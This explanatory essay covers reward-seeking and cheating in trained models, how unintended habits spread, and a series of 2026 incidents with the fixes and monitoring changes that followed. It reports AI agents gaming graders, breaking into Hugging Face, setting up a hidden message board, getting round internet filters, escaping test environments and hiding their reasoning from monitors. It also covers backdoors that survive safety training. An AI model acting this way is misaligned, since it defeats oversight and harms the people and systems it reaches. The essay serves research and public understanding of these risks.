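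The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

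The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty was rewarded, so a test under that condition would have made it look very honest. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests were also all in coding environments, and a user's approval might influence the same model more in ordinary conversation.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is compatible with the finding that GPT-OSS-120b can learn to cheat without becoming malicious. A model may care too much about its score and still not want to harm anyone, as seems to have been true of the agents in the July 2026 incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face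 Incident* likewise interprets the incident as the work of an AI that had learned to want success on its task and the capabilities that bring it.

Cheating can also pass from one model to another. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four small games with planted loopholes. In one, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were right. When audits were rare, they learned to claim they were always right. Models that had learned one exploit generally found others more easily. Fine-tuning a model on the output of one that cheated made it cheat more often, and developers often train new models on the output of old ones.

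### Why a habit can spread without a reward

Training can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward, provided that it tends to occur in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits through generations. For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, a simple form is

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(w_1 - w_0)}{\bar{w}}$$

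Here p is the share of answers with the trait, w₁ and w₀ are the average rewards of answers with and without it, and w̄ is the average reward of all answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers begin with a search for the grader's code, and their average reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the rest. If each round of training changes each answer's frequency in proportion to its reward, the share of answers that begin with this search rises by 3.1 percentage points in the first round and reaches about 61% after ten rounds.

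In the paper's toy experiment, actions were rewarded only for their quality. A trait that was positively correlated with quality still became more common, and one that was negatively correlated became rarer. A trait that never appeared couldn't spread, however useful it would have been.

*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to study when training favours thinking about reward (reward-seeking) over simply doing things that earn it. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, whereas a trick specific to one environment is useful only there. More varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough extra variety can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) reaches a similar prediction with a more general mathematical framework. For the same computing power, more varied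 training should favour strategies that work across environments.

This is awkward because variety was the remedy for goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun. But if the grader is right in every environment, "do the task" and "satisfy the grader" both earn full marks, so variety can't separate them. If the grader is sometimes wrong, training favours satisfying the grader over doing the task. The experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS is some evidence against the prediction, since the models learned separate tricks even though the tasks were varied. However, nearly all of those tasks were programming.

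Good behaviour can also carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell almost to zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also raised the test score, but did not improve the results of separate audits. A repair aimed at one observed failure may therefore fix little else. In this case, practice at giving advice, which is fuzzy work, improved the models' conduct more than training on the failure itself.

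### Who finds out

Few people can learn from AI failures in air combat, because few hear about them. During the flights before the 2023 dogfights, the pilots aboard the X-62A switched between several AI agents to compare them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force therefore probably knows much about which agents did badly and why. But the results of the dogfights are classified, so researchers working on driverless cars or medical robots can't use that knowledge.

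A trading firm has its own reasons not to disclose how an agent lost money. The details could show rivals how to cause the same loss, and they might frighten clients. Regulators can reconstruct a failure that disturbs a whole market because exchanges keep records of every order. They did this within five months of the 2010 crash. But if a loss affects only one firm, outsiders may never learn of it.

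Irregular considers cyber operations the best place to learn, because security teams keep detailed logs, have set procedures for incidents and are used to opponents who adapt. It argues that if people can't understand and contain agents there, they will find it even harder in fields where they can see less. Hugging Face's response in July 2026 supports this. Its security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun to reconstruct it before anyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

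According to Irregular's account of the campaign disclosed in 2025, the operators divided the intrusion into thousands of small jobs, each of which looked like ordinary security work. The intrusion was recognisable only from the whole sequence. A more careful group could spread the jobs over several AI companies so that none of them saw the whole sequence, which would limit the use of even detailed logs.

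Logs also need a reader. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on the July evaluations. The company later found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Other incidents in 2026 came to light at very different speeds:

| Incident | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board, starting on 12 May | One team saw signs in late May; the company linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July |
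| An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics site in June | The authorities were told in September |
| Claude models escaped from outside test environments three times | Anthropic found the escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs |
| An OpenAI research model got round its internet restrictions on 20 September | A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes |

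In the Claude cases, two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Both had the kind of records that Irregular has in mind. What the public knows about such failures therefore depends heavily on AI companies reviewing their own tests and publishing what they find.

### What followed the July incident

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced five days later that its models were responsible. The announcement left a lot out, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. The full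 reports came out on 26 August, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters that the company still hadn't disclosed.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, disagreed with the company's description. He thought talk of AI "going rogue" moved the blame from a badly run experiment to the model.

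OpenAI's repairs went well beyond one test's score. It isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It expanded the use of graders that look at how an agent did a task and give credit for stopping when the task is broken. It also began training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August while this work went on.

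On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the monitor's alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. According to 北京商报, this happened even though the training already penalised such escapes.

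Five days later OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The announcement came within hours of another disclosure, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

Since the pause ended on 1 October, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without live internet access. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links this change to the series of incidents. A central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The problems they found included escapes from hardened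 virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Two of the changes could help people outside the company learn from the next failure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety argument before they continue any large reinforcement learning run, though it concedes that such arguments are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, the company let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms, including rules on disputes and publication.

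### Good practice or a bad place to start?

The order in which agents fail matters most for the risk of a catastrophe, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. The optimistic view is that agents fail early in crisp domains, while they are still too weak to do much damage. The July incident fits this view well. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers, and within three months OpenAI had changed its training, monitoring and containment.

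The pessimistic reading is that these are the worst places to make mistakes. The agents can do direct harm through weapons, skill at breaking into networks or control of large sums of money. Their operators are afraid of falling behind and often have to keep the agents' failures secret. The usual repair is to add whatever the score left out, as engineers did when they gave the X-62A's agent the F-16's structural limits, but this doesn't work for disputed tasks such as pension reform.

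A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let R₀ be the risk of a catastrophe at the start, and suppose that more capable agents multiply it by g between one early failure and the next. Let v be the chance that the people building the next agents learn about a failure, and r the share of the risk that their repair then removes. After n failures, the expected risk is

$$R_n = R_0\,[\,g\,(1 - v r)\,]^n$$

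If g is 1.5 and r is 0.5, early failures reduce the risk only if developers learn about more than two-thirds of them. If developers learn about 90%, the risk falls by more than 60% over five failures. If they learn about only 20%, it grows to about four and a half times its original level.

The numbers are invented, but each factor corresponds to something in the evidence. Secrecy lowers v, so people would learn less from the same failure in a classified air combat programme than at OpenAI. The experiments on carry-over concern r. Repairing a narrow policy probably does nothing for an AI adviser, but teaching a general model to stop when a task is broken might help in many kinds of work. The September escape suggests that r was well below 1 even between two very similar failures at the same company, two months apart. The model also assumes that no early failure is itself the catastrophe,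 but on the pessimistic reading one could be.

### Why military use may be harder

CNAS gives the most detailed reasons to expect trouble in military systems. It first distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let an Iraqi missile through, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers could trace that error and correct it. A neural network has no such lines of logic for them to inspect. A wrong goal can also become more dangerous as a system becomes more capable.

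Misalignment may also be more likely in war. Conflict is full of situations that didn't occur in training, and an enemy will try to create more of them, so a wrong goal that went undetected in tests has more chances to affect what an agent does. Language models are also trained on many stories about military AI turning on its operators, and there is some evidence that such stories influence how models behave.

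Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work requires secrecy, deception and force. A military model must deceive an enemy when authorized but never deceive its own commander. CNAS considers this much harder to teach than honesty in general. Human officers manage it, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is a reason to worry that a model trained to break a rule in one setting will break other rules elsewhere.

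CNAS also doubts that more training would remove the problem. When Anthropic researchers planted hidden misbehaviour in models, it survived safety training and did not show until a trigger appeared. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning. Tests are becoming less informative because models increasingly recognise them. On some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor.

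Several of these points have good replies, some of them from CNAS. Researchers had deliberately introduced the misbehaviour that survived safety training, so it may be harder to remove than misbehaviour that arises by accident. Experiments in which models blackmail an executive rely on contrived situations, and as of March 2026 models had behaved worse in experiments than in real use. Some newer models were both more capable and better behaved than their predecessors, so the problem doesn't have to grow with capability. CNAS also acknowledges that there has been little research on whether a military setting makes models misbehave more. In the later experiment, cheating stayed within programming, which weakens the concern that permitting one kind of misbehaviour leads to others.

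Much of the argument doesn't apply to narrow policies either. Falco wasn't trained on stories about rebellious machines, couldn't recognise a test and had nothing to conceal. The points about unfamiliar situations and wrong goals do apply to it, and those are the ones that matter for air combat in the near future. The rest of the argument is relevant to the general models that the Pentagon is adopting for planning, intelligence and cyber operations.

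Militaries also limit what a system can reach and do, which keeps the damage from a wrong goal small. CNAS expects pressure to loosen those limits, because a planning system is more useful when connected to command systems, and a hacking agent is more useful with open internet access. It therefore recommends exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators and tries to get past the safeguards, using the same access to emails and code that the model would have. A defence ministry could run these exercises in private and learn from the simulated failures, but the lessons would probably be classified too.
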